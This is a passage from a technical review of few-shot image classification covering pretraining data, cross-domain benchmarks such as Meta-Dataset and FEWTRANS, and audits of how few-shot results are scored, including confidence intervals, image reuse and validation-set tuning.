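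Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extend the result to many kinds of task and loss. They measure the diversity of the source tasks with a single number $\nu$ and divide the error from the representation by it. That error falls inversely with the square root of the number of source examples, so if $\nu$ is halved, it takes about four times as many source examples to make up for it. Source tasks are diverse in this sense if together they use all the features a new task might need, whereas Miranda and colleagues measured the distances between tasks.

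These bounds alone do not explain one-shot learning. The theorem of Du and colleagues requires many more target examples than features, so even with 50 features it needs more than the 25 labelled images in a 5-way 5-shot task. Even if some weighted sum of those features gives the right answer, the learner still has to find the 50 weights. The nearest-mean classifier works with fewer examples because it relies on a stronger assumption, that each class forms a compact cluster.

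## Changing the source data: new domains and larger pretraining

Whether images of a new class form a compact cluster depends on the data used to train the backbone, called the prior data. Most of the comparisons so far varied the method and kept the prior data fixed, often at the 64 base classes of miniImageNet, but other researchers have varied the prior data while using the same method. Prior data are in-domain if they are of the same kind as the test tasks, such as photographs of other everyday objects, and cross-domain if they are of a different kind, such as photographs of objects when the test uses X-rays. The test classes are new in both cases.

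### Ten collections instead of one

*Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) combines ten image collections: ImageNet, Omniglot, aircraft, birds, textures, fungi, flowers, German traffic signs, sketches from the online game Quick, Draw!, and objects cropped from the everyday scenes in MSCOCO. Eight collections supply training classes. Traffic signs and MSCOCO supply only test tasks, so scores on them measure transfer to new domains. The benchmark also splits ImageNet by category, with carnivores for validation and devices for testing. Each episode draws its classes, usually 5 to 50, from a single collection and has up to 500 support images spread unevenly over the classes.

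"Meta-Dataset" trained seven methods twice, once on the training classes of ImageNet alone and once on the training classes of all eight collections. The table gives the accuracy of two of the methods in per cent. The fine-tuned baseline is an ordinary classifier with a new output layer fitted to the support set.

| Test collection | Prototypical Networks, ImageNet only | Prototypical Networks, all eight | Fine-tuned baseline, ImageNet only | Fine-tuned baseline, all eight |
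|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50.50 | 44.50 | 45.78 | 43.08 |
| Omniglot | 59.98 | 79.56 | 60.85 | 71.11 |
| Aircraft | 53.10 | 71.14 | 68.69 | 72.03 |
| Birds | 68.79 | 67.01 | 57.31 | 59.82 |
| Textures | 66.56 | 65.18 | 69.05 | 69.14 |
| Sketches | 48.96 | 64.88 | 42.60 | 47.05 |
| Fungi | 39.71 | 40.26 | 38.20 | 38.16 |
| Flowers | 85.27 | 86.85 | 85.51 | 85.28 |
| Traffic signs (test only) | 47.12 | 46.48 | 66.79 | 66.74 |
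| MSCOCO (test only) | 41.00 | 39.87 | 34.86 | 35.17 |

With the wider training data, Prototypical Networks gained 16 to 20 points on characters, aircraft and sketches, and lost 1.3 points on average on the other seven collections. Characters and sketches look least like ImageNet's photographs, so networks trained on ImageNet had the most to gain from seeing them. Prototypical Networks did not improve on the two test-only collections, traffic signs and MSCOCO. Other methods had mixed results on traffic signs, and only the fine-tuned baseline improved on MSCOCO, by 0.3 points. The broader training therefore taught the networks about the domains it included, but there was little sign that it made them better at learning in general.

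Part of the reason may be how Triantafillou and colleagues mixed the data. They picked a collection at random for each training episode, so ImageNet, with 712 training classes, got only about an eighth of the episodes. They regard finding better ways to mix sources as an open problem.

The baseline's accuracy of 66.79 per cent on traffic signs is 16 points higher than that of the best meta-learner trained on ImageNet, which is consistent with the bird test of Chen and colleagues. To measure what episodes contributed, Triantafillou and colleagues also trained networks by ordinary classification and applied each meta-learner's method for handling the support set only at test time. Episodic training usually improved accuracy a little when ImageNet was the only source. With all eight collections, it often gave no benefit and sometimes reduced accuracy.

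Tuning mattered as much as the prior data. Raising the step size of MAML's inner loop from 0.01 to about 0.1 increased its accuracy on aircraft from 34.50 to 56.24 per cent with the same ImageNet training. Dhillon and colleagues' transductive fine-tuning, which also uses the unlabelled queries, later beat the best of the first ImageNet-trained results on eight of the ten collections.

### From photographs to X-rays

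The test-only collections in Meta-Dataset are still colour photographs. *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (Guo, Codella and colleagues, 2019) uses four test sets that differ more and more from ImageNet. Crop disease images are ordinary photographs of an unusual subject. Satellite images lack perspective, skin lesion images also lack natural scenes, and chest X-rays lack colour as well. Every network was a ResNet-10 first trained on miniImageNet's base classes. The table gives 5-way 5-shot accuracies in per cent, where guessing scores 20.

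| Test images | Random weights, new classifier | Matching Networks | Prototypical Networks | Ordinary pretraining, frozen backbone | Ordinary pretraining, whole network fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop diseases | 69.68 | 66.39 | 79.72 | 87.48 | 89.25 |
| Satellite images | 58.00 | 64.45 | 73.29 | 75.69 | 79.08 |
| Skin lesions | 37.91 | 36.74 | 39.57 | 43.56 | 48.11 |
| Chest X-rays | 21.80 | 22.40 | 24.05 | 25.35 | 25.97 |

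The random-weights column shows what the support set can achieve with an untrained backbone. Subtracting it from the frozen-backbone column gives the contribution of the prior data: about 18 points on crops and satellite images, 6 on skin lesions and 4 on X-rays. This difference is a better guide to the effect of domain distance than raw accuracy, because skin and lung diseases are also hard for people to recognise. The X-ray labels may also limit accuracy. According to *Interpretable Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (2026), software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and one image can have several.

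Guo and colleagues reported that meta-learners averaged 12.8 points below fine-tuning across tasks with 5, 20 and 50 examples per class. The best meta-learner, Prototypical Networks, averaged 59.78 per cent, compared with 67.23 for fine-tuning the whole network. MAML's average of 38.75 is misleading because it counts as zero the four 50-shot tasks on which MAML ran out of memory. On the eight settings where MAML ran, it and Prototypical Networks both averaged 58.1.

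Guo and colleagues also stress that Matching Networks had a lower average accuracy than random weights, 50.21 per cent against 53.99. The gap comes entirely from the 50-shot tasks, where Matching Networks averaged 47.4 per cent and random weights 58.8. The two were within a point of each other with 5 examples per class (47.5 and 46.8) and with 20 (55.7 and 56.3). More labelled data should not hurt a nearest-neighbour method this much, so the drop from 20 to 50 examples probably reflects how Matching Networks handled large support sets rather than poor features.

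One technique designed for cross-domain tasks randomly scales and shifts features during training. It had worked on natural images, but here it lowered the average accuracy of Prototypical Networks from 59.78% to 56.72%.

Fine-tuning changed the weights of the first layer most on all four test sets. Raghu and colleagues had found that MAML barely changes its features on miniImageNet, so this looks like a contrast between familiar and unfamiliar domains. But the large changes in the first layer were not necessary, since adapting only the last layer averaged 67.41 per cent, slightly more than adapting every layer.

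### Hundreds of millions of images

Large-scale pretraining and few-shot learning developed as separate fields with separate tests. *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark* (Dumoulin et al., 2021) combined Meta-Dataset with VTAB, a set of 19 tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each. Some VTAB tasks use natural images, some use specialised images such as medical scans, and some require skills such as counting objects.

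Big Transfer (BiT), the main transfer method tested, trains a large network by ordinary classification and fine-tunes it on the support set. With ImageNet as its only source, it beat every other method by at least 3.5 points on Meta-Dataset and 10.4 on VTAB. With JFT, a Google collection of 300 million images, the leads were 7.8 and 14.4 points. These comparisons favour BiT because it used a much larger network than the meta-learners. Large networks are hard to train on episodes because the whole support set has to pass through the network at once.

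*Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images* (2021) compares smaller networks with a new meta-learner that can train on larger images. BiT with 18 layers scored 71.5 per cent on Meta-Dataset and 64.3 on VTAB, while CrossTransformers, a meta-learner with 34 layers, scored 71.6 and 50.5. Larger images raised the new meta-learner's score from 68.4 to 73.9 on Meta-Dataset, the best result in the table, and from 44.7 to 51.4 on VTAB, about 13 points below BiT. The meta-learners therefore did about as well as BiT on tasks like those they had trained for, but much worse on others.

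More pretraining data and larger networks did not help on every dataset. On Omniglot and on sketches, CrossTransformers trained only on ImageNet beat BiT trained on JFT. Larger BiT networks did worse than smaller ones on Omniglot. BiT did better on traffic signs when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images than on JFT's 300 million.

Dumoulin and colleagues then retrained on reduced versions of JFT, this time with a ResNet-50. When they deleted every image that also appears in the Meta-Dataset test collections (about 6,000 images, or 0.002 per cent of JFT), accuracy hardly changed. When they deleted all classes related to aircraft, birds and fungi (about 9 million images, or 3 per cent of JFT), accuracy on aircraft and birds fell drastically. The network's ability to learn a new bird from a few examples therefore depended on having trained on many other birds, not on having memorised the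 test images.

*Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2022) kept the nearest-average rule of Prototypical Networks and varied the pretraining, architecture and fine-tuning. A small vision transformer, a type of network that splits an image into patches, scored 97.0 per cent on miniImageNet after training on ImageNet without labels, with no episodic training. The same architecture trained with labels scored 98.8 per cent. The best five-shot score in the earlier comparisons, from networks trained only on the base classes, was 82.14 per cent.

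Those scores are not evidence of few-shot learning on new classes, because miniImageNet is a subset of ImageNet. The pretrained network had already processed photographs of all 20 test classes, and the second version had also trained on their labels. On CIFAR-FS, whose images come from a different collection, the two versions scored 79.8 and 84.6 per cent, and on Meta-Dataset they averaged 67.4 and 67.5 per cent. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that using outside data may violate definitions of few-shot learning that prescribe the source set, but they question whether that restricted problem is the best one to study when large datasets are freely available. They conclude that source data and architecture affect accuracy most. In tests on FEWTRANS, a more recent benchmark, the choice of pretrained model also mattered most.

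They recommend fine-tuning the backbone when the test domain is unfamiliar. How well this works depends on the step size, which they chose by trying several values on five extra labelled tasks from each domain. Someone with only one task from a new domain doesn't have those labels, and the reported number of shots doesn't include them.

### More classes or more images

Bigger collections usually have more classes as well as more images. Luo, Wu and colleagues varied the two separately in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (2023). In one series, they kept all 1,000 ImageNet classes and changed the number of images per class. In the other, they changed the number of classes and used every image in each. They tested the networks with the nearest-average rule on nine collections from Meta-Dataset, leaving out ImageNet.

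For networks trained with labels, extra images per class soon stopped helping, but extra classes kept reducing the error. The relation was close to a power law,

$$\text{error}\approx A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the number of training classes, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants. On logarithmic scales this is a straight line, and the correlation between the two logarithms was −0.999 for ordinary classification and −0.995 for Prototypical Networks. Each doubling of the classes removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. If $\alpha$ were 0.3, for example, that fraction would be 19 per cent. The result fits the theory of Maurer and colleagues, in which the error from the representation falls with the number of source tasks and not with the number of examples in each.

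As the amount of ImageNet training data grew, error on Omniglot and on skin lesions first fell and then rose. The Omniglot characters are not inherently hard, since Prototypical Networks trained on them make almost no errors. Luo and colleagues suggest that as a network trains on more photographs, what it learns becomes less suited to these tasks.

They also tested many training methods in combination with many ways of using the support set. The ranking of each hardly depended on the choice of the other. The table gives some of the 5-way 5-shot accuracies in per cent, averaged over the nine collections. The last row is CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. The other models were trained with ordinary classification.

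| Prior data | Backbone | Nearest average | Whole network fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, 38,400 images | 4 layers | 58.54 | 65.12 |
| miniImageNet, 38,400 images | ResNet-12 | 66.96 | 74.89 |
| ImageNet, over 1 million images | ResNet-50 | 78.96 | 84.92 |
| ImageNet, over 1 million images | Vision transformer | 80.65 | 88.48 |
| 400 million images with captions | Vision transformer | 83.04 | 90.26 |

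Pretraining on ImageNet instead of miniImageNet added 10 to 12 points, though part of that gain came from using a larger network. Going from ImageNet to 400 million captioned images, with the same type of backbone, added about two points.

Fine-tuning also added 6 to 8 points in every row. Luo and colleagues found that it was the best way to use the support set even on 5-way 1-shot tasks, as long as the backbone had a much lower learning rate than the new classifier. In earlier tests on Meta-Dataset, fine-tuning had seemed to overfit badly when examples were very scarce. According to Luo and colleagues, those tests used one learning rate for the whole network and compared methods on different backbones.

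Fine-tuning also helps more on some benchmarks than on others. miniImageNet tasks have 5 or 25 support images, while Meta-Dataset tasks average 88.5 for Omniglot and between 287 and 425 for the other collections. Luo and colleagues also measure how far the test tasks depart from the training tasks, based on which features matter. The shift is 0.056 for miniImageNet, 0.101 for crop diseases, 0.153 for satellite images, 0.186 for chest X-rays and 0.205 for skin lesions. A frozen backbone does well when the tasks are small and the shift is slight, as in miniImageNet, the benchmark on which researchers compared most meta-learners.

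### Better classifiers, worse few-shot learners

Networks that classify ImageNet better are not always better starting points for few-shot tasks. Luo and colleagues tested 36 networks trained on ImageNet with labels and 32 trained without them. Among the networks trained with labels, few-shot error on aircraft, birds, textures, fungi and flowers fell until ImageNet error reached about 23 per cent, the best level of 2017, and then rose as ImageNet accuracy improved further. On sketches, traffic signs and Omniglot there was no clear relation.

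Among the networks trained without labels, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet also tended to have higher accuracy on the few-shot tasks. The best of them got only 77 per cent on ImageNet but averaged over 83 per cent on the few-shot tasks, higher than any network trained with labels.

Neural collapse may explain this, because training with labels can erase detail that a later task needs. Luo and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their networks differ in architecture and training recipe as well as in the use of labels. Their result does show that gains on a standard benchmark can stop leading to better few-shot learning, even when the prior data stay the same.

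### How much do in-domain splits flatter the results?

The studies so far show that related prior data help, but they don't measure how much of an advantage standard benchmarks give by drawing the base and novel classes from the same collection. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego, 2026) measured this advantage on eight datasets. Five consist of symbols (Omniglot, Greek handwriting, Egyptian hieroglyphs, historical East Asian characters and handwritten music notation), and the other three are medical scans of organs, CIFAR-FS and miniImageNet.

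For each dataset, the researchers trained Matching Networks, Prototypical Networks and Relation Networks in several ways. Without pretraining, a network learned only from each task's support set. With in-domain pretraining, it first trained on other classes of the same dataset, as in the standard benchmarks. With cross-domain pretraining, it first trained on one of the other seven datasets, and the researchers averaged the results over these sources. The tasks had 5 or 20 classes, with 1, 5 or 10 examples of each.

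In-domain pretraining raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 percentage points over no pretraining, and cross-domain pretraining raised it by 23.75. The difference, 9.66 points, is an estimate of how much the standard design inflates few-shot results. Most of the gain remained when the domain changed, so a network can learn much that is useful from images unlike those in the test.

The average depends heavily on the choice of datasets. In-domain pretraining gained 37 to 46 points on the five symbol collections, clearly more than cross-domain pretraining. It gained 13.43 points on CIFAR-FS, 2.98 more than cross-domain pretraining, and 9.97 on miniImageNet, 2.02 more. On these two benchmarks, which dominated the debate about meta-learning, the advantage was therefore much smaller than the average, though it was still about as large as many differences between published methods.

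The experiment's setup limits what can be concluded from these numbers. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues rescaled all images to 40 by 40 pixels so that one network could process every dataset, and pretrained for only 4,000 episodes, where Chen and colleagues had used 40,000 to 60,000. Their in-domain networks scored 62.3 per cent on 5-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks, while the original papers on Matching Networks and Prototypical Networks reported over 98. The small images and short training may also explain why in-domain pretraining had only a small lead over cross-domain pretraining on miniImageNet. In-domain pretraining gained only ten points there, so cross-domain pretraining could fall far behind only if it gained almost nothing. Longer training on larger images might widen or narrow the gap.

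In-domain data were not always the best choice. On 20-way 5-shot Omniglot tasks, in-domain pretraining gave 61.7 per cent accuracy, while the seven other sources gave between 45.5 and 72.6 per cent. Cross-domain pretraining was less reliable with more classes. Its average gain fell from 23.64 points on 5-way tasks to 10 on 20-way tasks, and on the natural-image datasets it did worse than no pretraining.

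Adapting the network to the support set recovered much of the loss. Adaptation added an average of 7.69 points after cross-domain pretraining and 1.37 after in-domain pretraining, which would shrink the gap from 9.66 points to roughly 3. The cross-domain gain grew from 3.80 points with one example per class to 10.15 with ten. After in-domain pretraining, adapting to one example per class lowered accuracy slightly. Adaptation therefore helped most when the pretraining data were least suited to the task, which agrees with Luo and colleagues on fine-tuning.

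Labels on the source images mattered little. When the researchers treated each source image as its own class, with randomly altered copies as its examples, the gain with adaptation was 27.71 points, compared with 27.97 with real labels. The choice of source dataset mattered more. The best beat the worst by 11.2 points on average. The researchers therefore built a score that ranks sources before any pretraining, using simple dataset statistics and the overlap between the datasets' embeddings. The source it picked typically came within 1.37 points of the best one. But they selected the score because it correlated with gains on these same eight datasets, so it still needs testing on others.

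### New classes, new domains and "unseen" tasks

A split by class guarantees only that the labels differ. In the notation of Galan-Cuenca and colleagues, it requires $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{source}}\cap\mathcal{Y}_{\text{target}}=\varnothing$ and leaves the distribution of images, $P(X)$, free to be almost the same in both. They express the consequence with a relation borrowed from the theory of domain adaptation:

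$$R_{\text{target}}\;\lesssim\;R_{\text{source}}+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{disc}+\lambda.$$

The error on the new tasks is at most roughly the sum of three terms: the error on the source tasks, the distance between the distributions of the backbone's embeddings for the two sets of images, and a remainder $\lambda$, the combined error of the best single predictor for both. Classical theory doesn't prove this bound for disjoint classes, so it helps organise the problem but guarantees nothing. In this framing, the distance between embeddings can be close to zero even when the classes are new.

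miniImageNet contains pairs of related classes, including pipe organs and electric guitars, house finches and robins, meerkats and ferrets, and two kinds of sailing boat. When one class in a pair is a base class and the other is novel, the features that make the new task easy come from the base-class data.

The same reasoning applies when a developer calls a task "unseen" by a frontier model. This may mean that the training data lacked the exact test items, their whole category, related categories as well, or the entire domain. A search for copies of the test items supports only the first meaning. Removing such copies from JFT changed almost nothing, but removing related classes changed a great deal. Dumoulin and colleagues could test this by retraining a ResNet-50 without the material in question. Retraining a frontier model for each benchmark would cost far too much, so the contribution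 of related material usually remains unknown.

An easier check is to test the same model with and without the task examples. The difference measures what the examples added, even when nobody knows exactly what the training data contained. Sorscher and colleagues found that the name of a new class worked about as well as one photograph. Someone looking only at the one-shot score would have attributed to the photograph knowledge that the backbone already had.

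## Audits of how few-shot results are scored

Many methods in these comparisons differ by only one or two percentage points. Whether such a gap is meaningful depends on how the researchers drew the test tasks and calculated the margin of error, and on which labelled data they used to tune each method. An honest experiment that follows the field's usual conventions can still mislead on each of these points.

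### How many episodes a score needs

Chen and colleagues reported MAML's five-shot accuracy on miniImageNet as 62.71 per cent, plus or minus 0.71, from 600 episodes. The 0.71 is half the width of a 95 per cent confidence interval, which comes from the formula

$$h=\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $T$ is the number of episodes and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of accuracy from one episode to the next. Solving for $\sigma$ gives $0.71\times\sqrt{600}/1.96\approx 8.9$. The same trained network could easily score 54 per cent on one task and 71 on the next.

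Some of this spread comes from the small query sets. With 80 queries and an accuracy of 62.7 per cent, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 5.4 points. The remaining $\sqrt{8.9^2-5.4^2}\approx 7$ points come from differences in the classes and support images between episodes, and adding queries would not reduce them.

The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so narrowing it from 0.71 to 0.2 takes $(0.71/0.2)^2\approx 12.6$ times as many, or about 7,500. Comparing two methods is harder. If each has an interval of 0.71 from its own random episodes, the interval for the difference is $\sqrt2$ times as wide, or 1.0.

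Testing two methods on the same episodes gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, because a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of 0.675 between the accuracies of two methods on the same traffic-sign tasks. If the accuracies have equal variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$ instead of $2\sigma^2$. At $\rho=0.675$, this narrows the interval for the difference from 1.0 to 0.57 points without extra episodes.

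### Same images, new episodes

Running 7,500 episodes adds no new data. The novel classes of miniImageNet contain 12,000 images, and a five-shot episode in the format of Chen and colleagues uses 105 of them, so 7,500 episodes would use each image about 66 times. The resulting interval of 0.2 points shows how much the score would vary across new episodes drawn from the same 12,000 images, but not how much it would vary with new photographs.

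Lafargue and colleagues compared two ways of drawing tasks on nine of Meta-Dataset's ten collections. They first drew 600 tasks in the usual way, which lets an image appear in many tasks. Then they drew tasks without reusing any image until the collection ran out. The table gives 5-way 5-shot accuracies in per cent for logistic regression on CLIP's features.

| Test collection | Images | With reuse | Without reuse |
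|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 840 | 79.59 ± 0.52 | 84.00 ± 4.50 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 75.79 ± 0.85 | 69.90 ± 5.59 |
| Traffic signs | 39,252 | 82.99 ± 0.87 | 77.02 ± 0.92 |
| Sketches | 7,710,295 | 75.79 ± 0.66 | 75.54 ± 0.36 |

Each task uses 100 images, so the textures collection provides at most eight separate tasks, and its interval grows almost ninefold when images are not reused. The sketch collection is so large that 600 tasks use only a small fraction of it, and its interval is narrower without reuse. On traffic signs the average fell by six points, more than either interval would explain, perhaps because using up an unbalanced collection changes the mix of classes. By the same arithmetic, miniImageNet's novel classes provide 114 separate five-shot episodes, which would widen MAML's interval from 0.71 to about 1.6 points.

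Pairing recovers much of the lost precision. Lafargue and colleagues compared three ways of using the support set on two backbones, which gave 135 comparisons over the nine collections. Without reuse, separate intervals showed significant differences in 57 comparisons and paired tests in 94. The usual method, with reuse, had shown significant differences in 114, but the paired tests failed to confirm 12 of these. The ranking reversed in one case, on traffic signs, where a fine-tuned DINO network (a vision model trained without labels) was significantly ahead of a nearest-average classifier on CLIP's features under the usual intervals but significantly behind it under the paired test.

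A claim that one method is better in general also depends on which datasets the researchers chose. In *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues, who are not the *LibFewShot* group, tested classifiers on 4,800 combinations of dataset, backbone, number of examples, random draw and text prompt. Results on the same dataset share test images, so they calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole datasets, of which there were ten. Treating the 4,800 combinations as independent would have made the intervals about ten times narrower.

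### One user, one support set

Most users have only one support set, so their accuracy may be far from even a precise average over many tasks. Luo, who had led *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*, returned to this problem with Zhang and other colleagues in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026), which introduced a benchmark called FEWTRANS. They fine-tuned a small version of DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels on 142 million images, on one-shot tasks from EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes. Accuracy ranged from under 50 to over 80 per cent, depending on which images the task contained. Earlier studies of pretrained models had often reported averages over one to three such tasks, without error bars.

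Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, searched for the best and worst support sets for each test task, choosing from 400 candidate images per class. To find the worst, they replaced one support image at a time with whichever candidate lowered accuracy most, and they found the best by doing the reverse. On one-shot miniImageNet tasks, MetaOptNet's accuracy averaged 59.0 per cent, with a worst case of 4.8 and a best case of 80.4. On five-shot tasks, the average was 75.5, the worst case 9.5 and the best 85.4, so the worst set lost 66 points from the average while the best gained only ten. The harmful images were ordinary photographs, and most looked typical of their classes. A user is very unlikely to meet the worst case by chance, because a one-shot task has about ten trillion possible support sets and the search used the query labels to choose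 among them.

### The validation set illusion

Every method has settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the support set. In ordinary machine learning, researchers choose the values that give the best accuracy on a separate set of labelled validation images. A person with only five labelled images has no such set. Luo and colleagues use the term "validation set illusion" for few-shot results that depend on a validation set.

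Choosing settings in advance doesn't work well either, because the best ones vary. Across ten one-shot tasks from EuroSAT, the best number of training passes ranged from 15 to 40, the best learning rate for the backbone varied 25-fold, and the best rate for the classifier varied 20-fold. On a single task, accuracy ranged from about 20 to over 60 per cent depending on the settings. The settings that worked best on average also differed between datasets, from 10 passes for images of human actions to 50 for plant diseases. Some of this variation is probably noise, since several settings can be almost equally good. On one-shot aircraft tasks, nine combinations of settings all scored between 60.5 and 61.9 per cent, so the choice hardly mattered. It mattered much more on EuroSAT, where the nine scored between 42.5 and 71.0 per cent.

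Cross-validation is the standard way to choose settings without extra data. It holds back part of the support set, fits the classifier to the rest, and tests it on the held-back part. With one example per class, no example can be held back. With five, each round trains on four, which is a different task with different best settings. Luo and colleagues found that choosing settings by five-fold cross-validation did worse than using a dataset's average best settings, especially with few examples.

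Li and colleagues had more success on an easier problem. Their classifier represents each class by a blend of two embeddings, the average for its support images and CLIP's embedding of its name, so it has only one ratio to set. They chose the ratio that labelled the most support images correctly when each was left out in turn. Its accuracy was within 0.8 points of that of the best ratio on the test labels. The problem is easier because accuracy changes little over a broad range of ratios and every class contributes to the choice, whereas fine-tuning has several interacting settings and can fail abruptly. The method needs at least two examples per class.

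Using validation labels helps most when examples are scarce. Li and colleagues tested a classifier that mixes CLIP's predictions from class names with a statistical model fitted to the support images. With two examples per class, it scored 70.2 per cent when they chose the mixing weight using validation labels, 64.6 when they chose it from the support set alone, and 57.8 with a fixed default weight. With 16 examples per class, choosing the weight without validation labels lowered the score by half a point.

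*Unlocking Few-Shot Capabilities in LVLMs via Prompt Conditioning and Head Selection* (2026) still chose each method's settings by query-set accuracy on one random episode per dataset, then averaged the results over only five episodes. *LAMP* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which combines predictions from several layers of CLIP, tested how much its results depended on validation labels. Its four-shot EuroSAT tasks have 40 support images, while the full validation set has 5,400. With the full set, the method beat its baseline by 5.3 points on one backbone and 6.7 on another. With four validation images per class, the gains fell to 3.3 and 4.9. With one per class, the selection procedure fell back on the baseline in 19 of 20 cases.

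Validation images are labelled examples, so one remedy is to count them. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) recommends that when a method uses up to four validation images per class, the methods it is compared with should get the same number as additional training images. The correction can be large. Averaged over eleven datasets with one backbone, Ye and colleagues' method beat its baseline by 1.45 points at four shots, but the baseline gained 3.08 points when trained on eight images per class instead of four.

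### Averaging over settings

FEWTRANS avoids choosing settings altogether. For each task, Luo and colleagues adapt the model once with each of $N$ combinations of settings, average the resulting class scores, and predict the class with the highest average:

$$S(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i(x),$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the list of class scores that the model gives image $x$ after adaptation with settings $i$. Suppose that three combinations put the correct class ahead of its rival by 2 points, ahead by 1.5, and behind by 1. Someone who picked a combination at random would be wrong a third of the time, but the average puts the correct class ahead by 0.83. The method fails if a bad combination is confidently wrong by a wide margin.

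On one-shot EuroSAT tasks, nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes had a mean accuracy of 59.98 per cent. Averaging predictions over learning rates and numbers of passes gave 70.72 per cent, close to the 71.01 of the best single combination. On aircraft, averaging predictions gave 63.28 per cent, higher than any single combination. Part of the gain therefore comes from averaging itself, which often improves accuracy, rather than from finding good settings.

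Luo and colleagues intend the procedure to penalize methods that work only with careful tuning, but the correlation between a method's sensitivity to its settings and the accuracy it loses by averaging is only 0.38. They also have to choose the range of settings, which they centre on values that worked on a separate dataset. Accuracy was about the same whether neighbouring learning rates in the grid differed by a factor of 3, 5 or 10.

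### What FEWTRANS found

Luo and colleagues started from more than 40 candidate datasets and kept ten: drawings of ImageNet classes, textures, CIFAR-100, flowers, human actions, satellite images, quick sketches, fungi, plant diseases and aircraft. They excluded datasets without meaningful class names, near-duplicates, tasks that current models almost solve, and collections with many wrong labels. Each task has between 2 and 15 classes and up to ten examples per class, and the number of examples varies between classes. They drew 600 tasks from each dataset and tested every method on the same tasks.

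The choice of pretrained model mattered most. With all weights fine-tuned, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet averaged 68.9 per cent over the ten datasets. Five newer networks with the same amount of training data scored between 77.4 and 78.0. A network trained on 14 million images reached 79.5, and CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, reached 82.7. The larger of two DINOv2 models reached 85.3, although DINOv2 had about a third as many images as CLIP. CLIP did poorly on fungi, at 54.8 per cent against 74.9 for the larger DINOv2. Many of the fungi have Latin names that rarely occur in captions.

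The choice of adaptation method mattered much less. With CLIP's image encoder, training only a new classifier scored 77.2 per cent and fine-tuning every weight scored 81.0. Seven specialised methods, most of which train a small number of added or selected weights, scored between 81.2 and 82.3. When the researchers also used CLIP's text encoder, six specialised methods scored between 80.1 and 81.5, and plain fine-tuning scored 82.7. On classes absent from the support set, which CLIP can recognise by name, all six specialised methods scored below unadapted CLIP's 69.3 per cent, while fine-tuning scored 71.3.

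Luo and colleagues found that fine-tuning millions of weights on a handful of images moved the weights very little. The change per block of the network had a length of 0.01 to 0.07, compared with 0.4 to 1.0 for LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. They suggest that staying close to the pretrained weights protects the model from the overfitting that might be expected with so few images.

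They also ran a paired test of full fine-tuning against LoRA, reportedly on 6,000 tasks. LoRA was ahead by 0.85 points on average, and the difference was not statistically significant on six of the ten datasets. However, the published statistics do not fit 600 tasks per dataset. In a paired test, the test statistic equals the standardized effect size times the square root of the number of tasks, and the reported values fit about 50 tasks per dataset. With so few tasks, a non-significant result is weak evidence that two methods are equal. The stronger evidence is that the gap is under a point, far smaller than the gaps between pretrained models. The other specialised methods did not get a paired test. Their intervals of about one point overlap with that of fine-tuning, but Lafargue and colleagues showed that paired tests often find differences even when intervals overlap.

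### Tasks that nobody needs to solve

Drawing classes at random also produces unrealistic tasks. Bennequin, Tami and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Image Classification Benchmarks are Too Far From Reality*, describe a typical tieredImageNet task as telling apart bathtubs, cabbages, pizzas, cardoons and a breed of dog. In their industrial projects, the classes were usually similar, such as different circuit boards or floor coverings. When they drew tasks with more closely related classes from the same test set, the one-shot accuracy of Prototypical Networks fell from 65.2 to 53.1 per cent, and to 42.0 per cent on the quarter of tasks with the most similar classes. The ranking of methods hardly changed. On tasks with 100 species of fungi, where guessing gives 1 per cent accuracy, no method reached 10 per cent with one example per class or 20 per cent with five.

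Equal class sizes in the query set favour some transductive methods, which learn from the unlabelled queries. Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022), in *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning*, varied the class proportions at random. PT-MAP, then the leading method on several benchmarks, forces its predictions to spread evenly over the classes, and lost 18 to 20 points. Some transductive methods scored below ordinary methods, which classify each query separately.

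### What a few-shot result has to report

Readers can judge a few-shot score only if its publishers supply several facts besides the average:

- **Every label used for the task.** This includes validation images and any extra tasks used for tuning. By this count, the best four-shot EuroSAT results of Ye and colleagues used 544 labelled images per class.
- **The prior data.** Publishers should name the pretrained model and its training data, and state whether those data include classes or image types close to the test tasks, which can inflate the score.
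- **The score without examples.** On FEWTRANS, CLIP scored 69.1 per cent from class names alone and 82.7 after fine-tuning, so the examples added 13.6 points. They added 2.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 31.2 on plant diseases.
- **How the researchers chose the settings.** The same procedure should apply to the baselines, which earlier studies often under-tuned, and to the prompts of language models, which researchers sometimes select on held-out examples.
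- **Accuracy on each task, for each method.** Publishers should also state how they drew the tasks and whether images recur. Other researchers can then run paired tests against new methods, and a user can see how low the score falls with an unlucky support set.

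## Networks trained on many tasks to learn in context

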